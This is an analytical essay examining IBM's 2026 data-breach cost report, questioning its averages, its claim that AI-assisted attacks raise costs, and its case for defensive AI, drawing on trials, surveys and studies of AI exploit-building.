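IBM's headline figures are all averages, and its announcements give no median, so the cost of a typical breach in the sample is unknown. The average can be far higher than the median. Romanosky (2016), in *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents*, analysed a commercial database of more than 12,000 incidents, fewer than a tenth of which had a recorded cost. Data breaches cost nearly $6 million on average, which is not far from IBM's figure today and about 35 times the median of about $170,000.

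That study predates most modern ransomware, and its dollar amounts are a decade old. IBM's sample probably has a much smaller gap between average and median, because it excludes the extremes and leans towards larger organisations. But the comparison shows that two people can truthfully describe the cost of the same breaches, one as "millions" and the other as "under $200,000".

The Cyentia Institute, an American research firm that studies publicly recorded losses, deals with this by reporting a median alongside the loss that only one incident in 20 exceeds. A board can use the median to plan for an ordinary bad year and the higher figure to decide how much insurance to buy. IBM's average is of limited use for either. But public records have their own bias toward expensive incidents, because listed companies have to disclose serious losses to investors, while a small firm that pays $50,000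 to clean up a breach usually tells nobody.

Insurance claims are better evidence of money spent, because insurers ask for invoices before paying. Insurers that mainly serve small and medium-sized firms typically report average claims in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, a small fraction of IBM's figure. Much of the gap comes from the size of the insured firms. Some claims may also have nothing to do with stolen data, since many policies cover payment fraud. Policies tend to exclude the long-term loss of customers and stop paying at a limit, so claims tend to understate the full cost of a serious breach. IBM's method may overstate it by counting losses that nobody can verify.

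Multiplying the cost per record by the number of records is a particularly unreliable way to estimate the cost of a large breach. IBM's 2026 report gives a cost of $192 per record for customers' personal data, which would make a breach of ten million records cost $1.9 billion. IBM warned against such calculations in its 2025 report because its figures came from breaches with at most about 113,000 records. Much of the cost doesn't grow with the number of records. Investigators have to find the same intruder whether the stolen file has 50,000 names or ten million, and emailing one more customer costs almost nothing.

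An insurer or government estimating the total damage from many breaches needs the average, because multiplying it by the number of breaches gives the total. Using the median instead would leave out most of the money. But for one company estimating the cost of its own breach, the $4.99 million average is probably too high if the company is small, and could be far too low if it holds the records of millions of people.

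## Whether AI makes breaches more damaging

IBM and much of the coverage treat the higher cost of AI-assisted breaches as evidence that AI is making breaches more damaging. In full, the argument runs:

1. AI-assisted breaches cost more than other malicious breaches.
2. The cost difference has grown since the 2025 report.
3. Attackers' use of AI causes the difference.
4. Therefore, AI is driving up the damage from data breaches.

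IBM's figures are fairly good evidence that AI-assisted breaches cost more than others. The evidence that they make up a growing share of breaches covers only two years, and nobody has tested whether AI causes the higher cost. Even if all three claims are true, AI accounts for only a small part of the rise in the average cost of a breach.

### The cost difference

Malicious breaches cost an average of $6.04 million when attackers used AI and $5.03 million when they did not, according to ComplexDiscovery. Those with AI therefore cost $1.01 million, or 20%, more.

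In its announcement, IBM instead compares $6 million with the $4.99 million average for all breaches. This comparison is worse because the overall average includes accidents, which tend to cost less. In IBM's 2025 report, breaches that began with an employee's mistake or a system error cost about $3.6 million, while those that began with phishing cost $4.80 million. Attacks alone would therefore usually have a higher average cost than all breaches, even if no attacker used AI. The overall average also includes the AI-assisted breaches.

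The choice of comparison hardly matters this year, because the expensive AI-assisted breaches raise the overall average by nearly as much as the accidents lower it. "About $1 million more" is therefore correct on either comparison, though partly by luck.

The $1.01 million is also less solid than it looks, because it comes from only about 83 AI-assisted breaches. Their extra cost adds up to about $84 million, and ten breaches that each cost $8.4 million more than the rest could account for all of it. IBM doesn't publish how widely individual costs vary. If their standard deviation (a measure of spread) were $4 million, the 95% margin on the difference between two random samples of this size would be:

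1.96 × √(4² ÷ 83 + 4² ÷ 248) ≈ $1.0 million

The 248 are the other malicious breaches. With that much variation, chance alone could barely produce the difference. If the standard deviation were $3 million, the margin of error would be about $0.75 million and chance would be a less likely explanation.

The true difference could also be larger than $1.01 million. Some victims who answered "no" probably missed the attacker's use of AI, so the comparison group contains AI-assisted breaches too. If AI does make breaches more expensive, including those cases in the comparison group shrinks the measured difference.

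### The change since 2025

IBM first estimated the cost of AI-assisted breaches in its 2025 report. They cost $4.49 million on average, almost the same as the $4.44 million average for all breaches.

The 2025 report gives no average cost for malicious breaches without AI, but its other figures suggest that AI-assisted breaches were no more expensive than other attacks. Breaches through the seven malicious attack methods it lists, from phishing to physical theft, cost an unweighted average of $4.57 million. Those that began with phishing of any kind averaged $4.80 million, and AI-generated phishing was the most common type of AI-assisted attack that year.

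The average cost of an AI-assisted breach rose by 35% in one year, while the overall average rose by 12%. Attackers may have become that much more effective, since AI models improved a great deal over the period and the mix of attacks moved from phishing towards deepfakes. But Ponemon recruited different organisations each year, and the AI-assisted group was small both times, so two yearly figures aren't enough to show a trend. If the difference is still near $1 million in the 2027 report, chance will be a much less likely explanation.

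Costs also rose faster than average in IBM's other two AI categories, neither of which requires the attacker to use AI. The average cost of a breach involving shadow AI rose by 16%, to $5.39 million. For attacks on AI systems, the average rose by about 20%, from $4.46 million to the $5.33 million that Kiteworks gives. The categories overlap, so some of this could come from counting the same expensive breaches more than once. Organisations that reported any AI involvement may also have been richer or larger than the rest this year, in which case the attackers' tools would not be the main reason for the higher costs.

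### Speed, scale and reach

IBM says AI makes breaches more damaging because it makes attackers faster and lets them do more. In her article for IBM, Kessem writes that faster attacks leave less time to detect and contain a breach, and that this "directly drives higher losses". In IT Brew's *AI powers a 12% YOY increase in data breach costs* (2026), Patrick Fussell, who leads the X-Force team that simulates attacks, puts more emphasis on how far attackers get. He thinks they are getting further into organisations and taking more data, which the article calls a bigger "blast radius". He describes one version of this idea as "very likely" and another as his "guess".

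Scale is the weakest part of the explanation, because reaching more victims increases the number of breaches, not the cost of each one. IBM argues in the German edition of its announcement, which Silicon Saxony reprinted, that AI increases the damage to companies by letting attackers send personalised messages to many potential victims. But the average cost of a breach could even fall, because cheap attacks make small companies worth attacking. Total damage could rise steeply at the same time, and IBM's study wouldn't show the rise because it doesn't count breaches.

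An attacker's speed should matter most when defenders would otherwise catch the intruder within hours or days. Victims in the study were much slower, taking 183 days on average to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld. If nobody notices a breach for six months, the attacker gains little by finishing in an afternoon instead of three weeks.

The average breach lifecycle barely changed, rising from 241 days to 247. Identification took two days longer and containment four. Baker Donelson writes that the increase "likely reflects" the growing complexity of AI-driven and other attacks. AI-assisted breaches make up only 14% of the sample, so they would have to last about 44 days longer than the previous year's average to account for all six days. That is possible, but neither IBM's announcements nor ComplexDiscovery's reading gives a lifecycle for AI-assisted breaches.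 The 2025 report gives lifecycles for shadow AI breaches and for each method of entry, but its section on AI-driven attacks has none.

Even a much longer lifecycle couldn't explain the whole cost difference. Breaches that lasted over 200 days cost $5.65 million on average. If every AI-assisted breach had lasted that long and cost as much as other slow breaches, their average would still be $0.39 million below the actual figure of $6.04 million.

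Kessem also converts the average breach cost into $1,100 an hour, which is roughly $4.99 million spread over the 183 days it takes to identify a breach. Spreading it over the full 247 days gives about $840 an hour. At those rates, six more days would add between $0.12 million and $0.16 million. But an hourly rate assumes costs build up steadily, and breaches that ended within 200 days already cost $4.32 million.

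The cost gap between slow and quick breaches grew from $1.14 million to $1.33 million, which Kiteworks connects to attackers speeding up. Most of that growth would have happened anyway, because a 12% rise in all costs also widens the gap by 12%.

National figures don't show costs rising and falling with the length of the breach lifecycle either. The table pairs the lifecycles in Silicon Saxony's reprint with the change in average cost, measured in local currency to remove the effect of exchange rates.

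| Place | Lifecycle, 2025 | Lifecycle, 2026 | Change in days | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 284 days | 315 days | +31 | −3% |
| Britain | 210 days | 225 days | +15 | −5% |
| Italy | 186 days | 187 days | +1 | +7% |
| Benelux | 253 days | 239 days | −14 | +6% |

Costs fell in the two countries where breaches lasted much longer, and rose in the Benelux countries, where breaches became shorter. Canada fits IBM's account better. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Canadian data breaches hit a record $7.11 million* (2026) reports that the average breach lifecycle there rose by 6%, to 205 days, and that costs rose slightly. These national samples are too small to disprove a link between time and cost, but they suggest that other factors easily outweigh it from one year to the next.

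The most plausible part of IBM's explanation is that AI lets attackers reach more data. An intruder with an AI agent can search many more systems in a night than a person can, and more stolen data means more customers to notify and more lawsuits. If this were happening widely, the average breach should expose more records. The number of records per breach did rise, by 3% in Britain and India and by 8% in Canada, but those figures cover all breaches, most of which had no known AI involvement. Costs also fell in Britain and rose 16% in India, even though breaches grew by the same percentage in both countries.

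The true cost difference could also be larger than reported, because Ponemon leaves out very large breaches. If AI mainly turns medium-sized breaches into very large ones, the sample would exclude the worst cases.

### Other explanations for the difference

Attackers didn't choose at random which victims to use AI against, so AI-assisted breaches may have cost more for reasons unrelated to AI.

According to IBM, AI-assisted attacks were most concentrated in financial services, where the average breach cost $6.3 million, and energy, where it cost $5.2 million. Both figures are above the overall average, so industry probably explains some of the cost difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because even if every AI-assisted breach had hit one of those two industries, in proportion to each industry's share of the 2025 sample, the expected average would be about $5.9 million.

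A more realistic assumption is that AI played a part in 40% of malicious breaches in finance and energy, compared with 25% across all industries. The mix of industries would then explain about $0.2 million of the $1.01 million. Kiteworks' reading is that 62% of AI-assisted attacks were in those two industries. IBM's wording contradicts this, but even if it were true, the mix would explain only about $0.6 million.

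Baker Donelson says that AI-related attacks had a substantial impact on costs in finance. But breach costs there rose by 13%, almost the same as the overall 12%. In energy, they rose by only 8%, from $4.83 million to $5.2 million. If AI were the main cause of rising costs, these two industries, which had the most AI-assisted attacks, should have seen larger increases than the rest.

**Country.** The United States could have a much larger effect, because the average breach there cost $11.5 million, compared with about $4.2 million elsewhere. If the sample had the same mix of countries as in 2025, about 36 of the malicious breaches were American. At the worldwide rate, nine of those would involve AI. If 18 did, the extra American breaches would produce the entire cost difference even if AI had no effect on costs anywhere. If 37% of the American breaches were AI-assisted, that would explain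 half the difference.

IBM's main announcement gives no AI-assisted share for the United States. A US share of 50% would be far above any published national figure, but 37% wouldn't be much higher than Australia's 32%.

A deepfake attack on a multinational could cost more than a stolen password at a regional firm simply because the multinational is bigger. Large companies have more staff to divert, more customers to lose and higher legal fees. They are also attractive targets for deepfakes because recordings of their executives are easy to find and many employees have never met those executives.

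Security Management reports that breaches involving phone or text phishing cost $5.29 million on average, and those involving social engineering, such as help-desk impersonation, cost $5.23 million. These averages include attacks with and without AI. Both are above $5.03 million, so attacks that rely on impersonation seem to cost somewhat more in general, but not by enough to explain $6.04 million.

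**Closer investigation.** An organisation that has lost millions is more likely to hire specialists, who are more likely to find signs of AI. Their fees also add to the cost of the breach. This can make AI-assisted breaches look much more expensive than others even if AI adds nothing to the damage, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose 100 breaches cost $8 million each and another 100 cost $3 million each. Attackers used AI in half of each group, but AI did not affect the cost. The victims of expensive breaches investigate thoroughly and detect 40 of their 50 AI-assisted attacks, while the victims of cheap ones detect only 10 of their 50. A survey would classify 50 of the 200 breaches, or a quarter, as AI-assisted. Their average cost would be $7 million, against $5 million for the rest.

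This explanation works better for malware than for deepfakes, the largest group, because victims can often recognise a deepfake without hiring specialists. If deepfake breaches turned out to be as expensive as the other AI-assisted ones, closer investigation would probably be a minor factor.

Some of these factors could also be part of AI's effect. If a gang could break into a bank only because it had a convincing fake voice, AI caused an expensive breach that otherwise wouldn't have happened, and adjusting for industry would hide some of the harm AI did. The mix of industries is a rival explanation only if the same gangs would have attacked the same banks anyway.

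Each explanation predicts something different, so more detailed figures could separate them:

| Explanation | Figures that would test it |
|---|---|
| AI makes attackers faster or extends their reach | Lifecycle and number of records exposed, with and without AI |
| AI-assisted attacks hit expensive industries | The cost difference within each industry |
| More of the victims were American | The cost difference without American organisations |
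| The victims were larger | The cost difference among organisations with similar headcounts |
| Victims of expensive breaches investigate more | The average cost of deepfake breaches alone, and of the 11% where the victim couldn't tell |
| Chance | The cost difference in the 2027 report |

Ponemon should already have most of this information, since it uses much of it to match its samples from year to year. IBM's announcements include none of these comparisons. An analyst with the full data could adjust for several factors at once but not all of them, because 83 breaches across 16 countries and regions is only about five in each.

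AI probably makes some breaches more expensive, because an attacker who can search and copy more data in the same time will sometimes do so. But modest differences in country and industry could together explain more than half of the $1.01 million gap, so AI's own effect may be much smaller.

### How much of the rise AI could explain

Suppose, in spite of these doubts, that AI caused the whole cost difference. Its effect on the average breach would still be small, because AI-assisted breaches make up only about 14% of the sample:

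0.14 × $1.01 million ≈ $0.14 million

The average cost of a breach rose by $0.55 million, from $4.44 million in 2025 to $4.99 million in 2026. AI assistance accounts for at most about a quarter of the rise, which is similar to the estimated effect of exchange rates. If AI caused only half of the cost difference between AI-assisted and other breaches, it accounts for about an eighth. The much smaller difference in 2025 added less than $10,000 to that year's average, so subtracting it changes these estimates little.

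Without the AI-assisted breaches, the average cost of a breach would have been about $4.82 million in 2026, compared with about $4.44 million in 2025. Breaches with no known use of AI by the attacker therefore became about 9% more expensive, and whatever caused that increase probably also caused most of the overall rise.

The limit of a quarter applies only to AI use that victims recognised. If AI was also involved in every breach where the victim couldn't tell, and added just as much to the cost, it would have raised the average by about $0.20 million, just over a third of the total rise. AI could also have raised the average by making malicious attacks a larger share of breaches, but that share rose only from 51% to 55%. Even if an attack costs $1 million more than an accident, that shift would add just $0.04 million.

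AI's effect on the average cost of a breach could grow quickly. If AI-assisted breaches doubled to 28% of the total and the cost difference stayed the same, they would add about $0.28 million to that average.

### Two errors in the coverage

Some articles, including Security Management's and Valverde's, mistakenly give $6 million as the average cost of all breaches, when it is the average for AI-assisted ones. Valverde writes that AI is "driving average breach costs to US$6 million".

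Other articles, in Claims Journal and eSecurity Planet, wrongly say that AI-assisted attacks raised the overall average by $1 million, to $4.99 million. If that were true, the average without AI would have been $3.99 million, 10% lower than the year before.

The second error probably started with IBM. Kessem's article describes AI-driven attacks as "adding an average of USD 1 million per breach" but doesn't make clear that the figure applies only to AI-assisted breaches. Alston & Bird avoid this ambiguity by writing that AI-driven attacks cost about $1 million more per breach than "traditional malicious attacks".

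## Whether the study shows that defenders need AI

IBM concludes that organisations should answer AI-assisted attacks with AI in their own security work. Its *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* (2026) calls for AI agents across "the full security lifecycle", from detecting an intruder to repairing the weakness. IBM's main evidence is a $1.93 million difference in average breach cost between organisations that used AI and automation extensively and those that used none. On its web page for the 2026 report, IBM calls this difference "cost savings".

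The difference exists in the sample, but the study's design can't establish that the tools caused it. IBM also hasn't published figures on how well the tools work against attackers who use AI.

### The $1.93 million difference

ComplexDiscovery gives the costs and breach lifecycles for extensive users and non-users. This table's figures for limited users are estimates calculated from the overall averages and IBM's statement that one in four organisations had not adopted the tools.

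| Use of AI and automation in security | Share of organisations | Average cost | Average lifecycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive | 36% | $4.00 million | 215 days |
| Limited | about 39% | about $5.3 million | about 255 days |
| None | about 25% | $5.93 million | 280 days |

The saving of almost $2 million applies only to companies that used AI and automation extensively. IBM's announcement credits it to companies that "reported using AI and automation", which sounds like all users. Extensive and limited users together averaged about $4.68 million, or $1.25 million less than non-users.

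The category also combines AI with automation, so it may include simple software that disconnects an infected laptop without using AI. IBM doesn't give a separate figure for AI.

ComplexDiscovery points out that even the correct figure is only a correlation, because the study doesn't control for how mature an organisation's security programme is. Organisations with mature programmes may both buy these tools and contain breaches faster for other reasons. A company with experienced staff, good records of its systems and a rehearsed response plan would probably have lost less money in a breach even without the tools.

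A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose breaches cost $3.5 million at each of 100 well-run organisations and $6.5 million at each of 100 badly run ones, and the tools don't change the cost for either group. If 80 of the well-run organisations and 20 of the badly run ones buy the tools, breaches will cost users an average of $4.1 million and non-users $5.9 million. Those averages are close to IBM's, even though the tools in the example had no effect.

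Going by IBM's own figures, faster containment seems to explain only part of the $1.93 million difference between extensive users and non-users. Breaches that lasted over 200 days cost $1.33 million more than shorter ones. Even if every extensive user had a short breach and every non-user a long one, that would account for only about two-thirds of the difference. The rest would have to come from something else, such as extensive users being smaller, holding less sensitive data or being better prepared.

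The global difference in breach costs between users and non-users probably doesn't simply reflect which countries the users are in. In India, users paid an average of INR 213 million per breach, about a third less than the INR 316 million non-users paid, and the gap worldwide is the same proportion. This match is only some evidence, because the Indian groups are small, perhaps 15 to 20 organisations each.

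The true saving could also be larger than $1.93 million. Big companies can more easily afford these tools and tend to have more expensive breaches, which would hide part of the benefit. The study also leaves out any breach that the tools prevented, and preventing breaches may well save more than making them cheaper to clean up.

A company deciding whether to buy AI tools would need to subtract their price, which IBM's figures exclude because it isn't a breach cost, and allow for years without a breach. If the company had a one-in-ten chance of a breach each year and the whole $1.93 million were a true saving, the tools would save it an average of $193,000 a year before subtracting their price.

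Even a proven saving wouldn't show that defenders need AI specifically because attackers have it. The $1.93 million figure covers all breaches in the study, including those caused by human error and IT failure, and only about 14% of the total were AI-assisted attacks. Testing IBM's argument would require the average costs of AI-assisted breaches and of other malicious breaches, each with and without AI on the defender's side. If the tools saved much more against AI-assisted attacks than against other malicious attacks, that would directly support IBM's conclusion. Ponemon should have the data, though splitting the roughly 83 AI-assisted breaches by how much the defenders used AI would produce small groups.

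### What controlled studies have found

Other researchers have tested security AI with better methods, though none of them measured the cost of a breach.

The most rigorous study is a randomised trial at Microsoft, which sells the tool it tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to work with or without an AI agent. Each analyst reviewed 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious and decided which were malicious. Analysts who worked with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Most of the gain came from letting the agent close the emails it classified as harmless, so analysts could concentrate on the rest.

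The 6.5-fold gain assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. The gain fell to 3.1 times when the agent caught 80% of malicious emails, 80% of the emails it flagged were malicious, and malicious emails made up a larger share of the total. Bono also planted errors to test whether analysts would notice them. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who could see its verdict missed the email too, compared with 17% of those working alone.

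*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), an earlier Microsoft paper, reports that administrators with an AI assistant were about 35% more accurate and 30% faster. These experiments used set tasks, so they are good evidence that the tools caused the improvement but weaker evidence of the tools' effect in a working security department.

Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, studied working departments instead. They compared 89 organisations that adopted Microsoft's assistant with 88 similar ones that didn't, using records of more than 95,000 security incidents. By the third month, adopters were resolving incidents about 30% faster relative to the comparison group. The first two months showed no clear effect, and the third-month result only just reached statistical significance. The researchers warn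 that a company may have bought the assistant because its security team got a bigger budget, which could also have paid for more analysts. IBM's data has the same problem, although comparing each group before and after adoption removes some of it here.

Their main analysis covers only incidents that analysts resolved within 12 hours of opening them. In IBM's study, victims took an average of 183 days to identify a breach. Saving an analyst a few hours on an investigation already under way would barely shorten that time, unless the analyst used those hours to find an intruder everyone had missed.

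In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The newest study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), compares 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. The 13 include IBM, which joined the programme in May.

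Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access to the model more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, adding about 36 per firm each month. The number they found themselves rose from about four a month to 32 after they got the model. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so the extra work didn't seem to create a backlog among the flaws they disclosed.

The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, but Mosk found no change in the number of flaws exploited. If firms disclose twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves. The result is still modestly good news, because attackers can learn how to exploit a flaw from its disclosure, and the extra disclosures don't seem to have helped them.

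The estimate also depends on which firms are used for comparison. Against 26 large firms outside China, which resemble the Glasswing firms more closely, the increase in disclosures was about 40% and only weakly significant. That comparison had to end in May, before Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that advanced AI helps defenders in practice. But it applies to companies that write widely used software, and most organisations in IBM's study only use such software.

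### The gap in defenders' use of AI agents

IBM stresses that half of breached organisations use AI agents to hunt for and contain threats, while only 18% use them to find and manage weaknesses in their systems. In her article for IBM, Limor Kessem takes this as a sign that many organisations use AI to react to suspicious activity. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes finding and managing weaknesses as the task for which agents are "most suited".

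The case for this view is reasonable. Verizon found that exploiting software flaws had become the most common way into victims' networks, and the Glasswing results suggest that AI is very good at finding such flaws. Repairing a flaw before anyone exploits it also avoids the whole cost of a breach, while catching an intruder quickly avoids only part of it.

But IBM goes too far when it says the gap leaves "known exposures to linger". The 18% are organisations that use AI agents for this work. The other 82% may scan for weaknesses with ordinary software, as companies have done for decades. And if an exposure is already known, the organisation needs someone to test and install the fix, often while the system is out of use, rather than an agent to find the exposure.

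AI has so far helped least with that last step. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers and reports and found no specific work on using AI to deploy fixes. The low figure of 18% may therefore partly reflect a shortage of suitable products during the study period, which had ended by March 2026.

The recommendation also fits IBM's headline finding poorly. Deepfake impersonation and AI-generated phishing made up 62% of the AI-assisted attacks in the study, and scanning for software flaws does little against a caller who imitates the finance director. Some checks against impersonation don't require AI. A help desk can stop many such calls by calling the person back on a known number before resetting a password, and the Arup employee discovered the deepfake fraud by checking with head office.

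Agents also add risk, because they need accounts and permissions that an attacker could take over. Only 46% of organisations in the study said they secured the credentials of machines and agents in their AI workflows, according to ComplexDiscovery. IBM's web page for the report warns against "racing to adopt agentic AI" without better security and governance. An organisation that followed IBM's advice to adopt agents but didn't secure them could become easier to attack.

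### The follow-up survey

IBM also presents organisations' spending plans as a response to the threat from advanced AI. It announced that 85% plan to spend more on security after learning what the newest models can do, compared with "just 64%" that planned to do so after a breach. The 64% is a share of the full sample, while the 85% is about 303 of the 356 follow-up respondents that had heard of the newest models. The gap therefore doesn't show that news about AI persuaded another fifth of organisations to spend more.

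IBM gives no figure for the 100 respondents that hadn't heard of the models. If none of them planned to spend more, the share among all 456 respondents would be 66%, almost the same as in the main study. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on whom IBM counts. Organisations that follow news about AI may also take security more seriously and have larger budgets. Another 146 organisations didn't answer the follow-up.

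Some of the 85% had probably decided to spend more before they heard about the models, since most organisations in the main study already planned an increase. Ponemon could check this by looking up the same 356 organisations' earlier answers. If 80% of them already planned to spend more, few changed their plans because of the news, but if only 60% did, many may have.

Three-quarters of organisations also told Ponemon that the new models were making them rethink how they use agents. These answers are useful evidence of what security managers worry about, but they don't show that the spending will work. IBM also doesn't report how much of that spending would go to AI.

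### Attacks "for thousands"

In its announcement, IBM describes a growing imbalance in which attackers can launch attacks "for thousands while breaches cost millions". The study is the source for the cost of breaches but not for the cost of attacks, since victims rarely know what their attackers spent. The Japanese edition of the announcement, IBM Japan's *「2026年データ侵害のコストに関する調査レポート」日本語版を公開* (2026), links the phrase to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), a news story about Anthropic's research on Mythos Preview.

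That research concerns flaws for which the software's maker has already published a fix. The fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and each computer remains vulnerable until its owner installs the fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly AI models could turn such fixes into exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits from 21 Windows fixes for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. It produced another eight from 18 fixes to the Firefox browser in roughly 12 hours.

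An exploit is only one part of an attack. The Windows exploits give full control of a computer to someone who already has limited access to it, so an attacker still has to get that access first. Xiao and colleagues say that a real campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, all of which take time and money. The $2,000 is therefore the price of the exploit alone. An attack can also cost less than that, since a fraudulent phone call can cost almost nothing.

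The contrast between thousands and millions also doesn't show that anything has changed. Long before attackers had AI, attacks such as phishing cost far less than the damage they caused. An attacker compares the cost of an attack with what the stolen data will earn, which may be a small part of what the victim loses.

IBM also combines a cost measured in one period with a laboratory result from a later one. The breaches in its study ended in February 2026, and Anthropic didn't announce Mythos Preview until 7 April, with access only for selected organisations. The model therefore can't explain why AI-assisted breaches in the study cost about $1 million more than other malicious ones.

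The claim is much stronger as a forecast. Xiao and colleagues point to a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. They estimate that Mythos Preview could have finished all eight Windows exploits before any computer on Microsoft's managed update service received the fix. Many organisations have relied on attackers needing weeks, and would be exposed if criminals had a model like this. The researchers mainly advise installing fixes faster and writing software in languages that rule out common kinds of flaw, neither of which requires buying security AI.

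It is less clear how soon criminals will have such a model. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model couldn't reliably attack well-protected networks on its own. A month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed an attack on a second network, which no model had done before, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Anthropic has since developed more models in the series, including Mythos 5, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions.

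In the middle of the year, rival models were some way behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on a US government test of this skill, compared with 40.7 for the best public American model and 21.4 for the leading Chinese model. Axios wrote in June that some open-source models were already finding flaws at a similar level, which may also be true, since finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. Britain's institute judged that the best Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models from four to seven months earlier. If that lag also applied to Mythos Preview, Chinese developers would have matched it by about November 2026. Costs also tend to fall, so "thousands" may soon be too high an estimate for this part of an attack.

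### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

IBM supports its warning with a survey of experts by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and elsewhere. According to ComplexDiscovery, the 2026 report cites their finding that AI will favour attackers "by 31.7 per cent" within two years, by 12.8% within five and by 0.46% within ten.

These percentages show how far the experts' average answers fell below an even balance between attackers and defenders. They are not forecasts of more attacks or more successful ones. Potter and colleagues asked the experts to rate the balance on a scale from 0, where only attackers benefit from AI, to 100, where only defenders do. The average answer for the next two years was 34.2, which is 15.8 points, or about 32%, below the midpoint of 50. The other two percentages are calculated the same way from the averages for five and ten years, which were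 43.6 and 49.8.

The researchers emailed the survey to colleagues and asked them to pass it on. Of the 129 people who opened it, only 34 completed it. Their opinions varied widely, and about 29% of the experts expected defenders to gain more even within two years. A random sample of about that size would have a margin of error of roughly eight points on the two-year average, so the expected advantage for attackers is probably more than chance. The five-year average is too close to 50 to tell.

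They also gave their answers in 2025, before Mythos. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a newer survey between late April and mid-July 2026. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 42 experts completed the cybersecurity part. Of these, 57% expected the balance to move in attackers' favour in the near term, and 81% thought all defensive capabilities were very likely to improve. The two views are compatible because defenders can improve and still fall behind.

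The best argument that attackers will gain more is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose AI fails can try again, but a defender whose AI wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers has caused the harm it was supposed to prevent. Defenders therefore have to test AI carefully before they trust it, while attackers can use it at once. Potter and colleagues add that the same tools often serve both sides, since a program that finds flaws to repair also finds flaws to attack. Because AI models search partly at random, the two sides may find different flaws in the same software, and attackers could then use the ones defenders haven't repaired.

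Fixes also reach users slowly. Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, says that attackers need only one exploit while defenders must patch everything, and that hospitals take 471 days on average to deploy fixes (summary of Song, 2025, in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*). An attacker who can turn a published fix into an exploit in a day would have more than a year to use it.

The argument for defenders is that attackers commonly have to complete several steps, each of which is an opportunity to detect them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. An intruder with a one-in-ten chance of being noticed at each of ten steps would get through unnoticed only about a third of the time. Defenders also own the systems, so they can search their code for flaws before releasing it, and a flaw they fix stays fixed for every customer who installs the update. AI developers can strengthen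 this advantage by giving defenders new models first, as Anthropic did with Glasswing.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers some experimental evidence for the same conclusion. It tested AI agents that attacked and defended computers in live hacking contests. When defenders had to keep their systems running and block every intrusion, their success rate didn't differ significantly from the attackers' rate of breaking in. This is weak evidence that the two sides are equal, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference, but it counts against the idea that attackers must always win.

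Much of the disagreement is about how quickly fixes reach users' computers. If they arrive within days, AI that finds flaws mainly helps defenders. If they take a year, attackers can use each published fix to learn about the flaw and exploit it on computers that don't have the fix yet. The Glasswing study can't settle this, because Mosk could observe when makers released fixes but not when users installed them.

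Whether defenders need AI probably depends on the organisation. A large software company can afford the best models and the staff to act on the results. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations that lag behind in security and may face attackers with AI while still relying on people. They arguably need help the most, but a small firm with no security staff would have nobody to run an AI agent or check its work. Automatic updates and a supplier that uses AI on its behalf would probably protect it better than AI it bought itself. IBM's study can't test this because its sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes.
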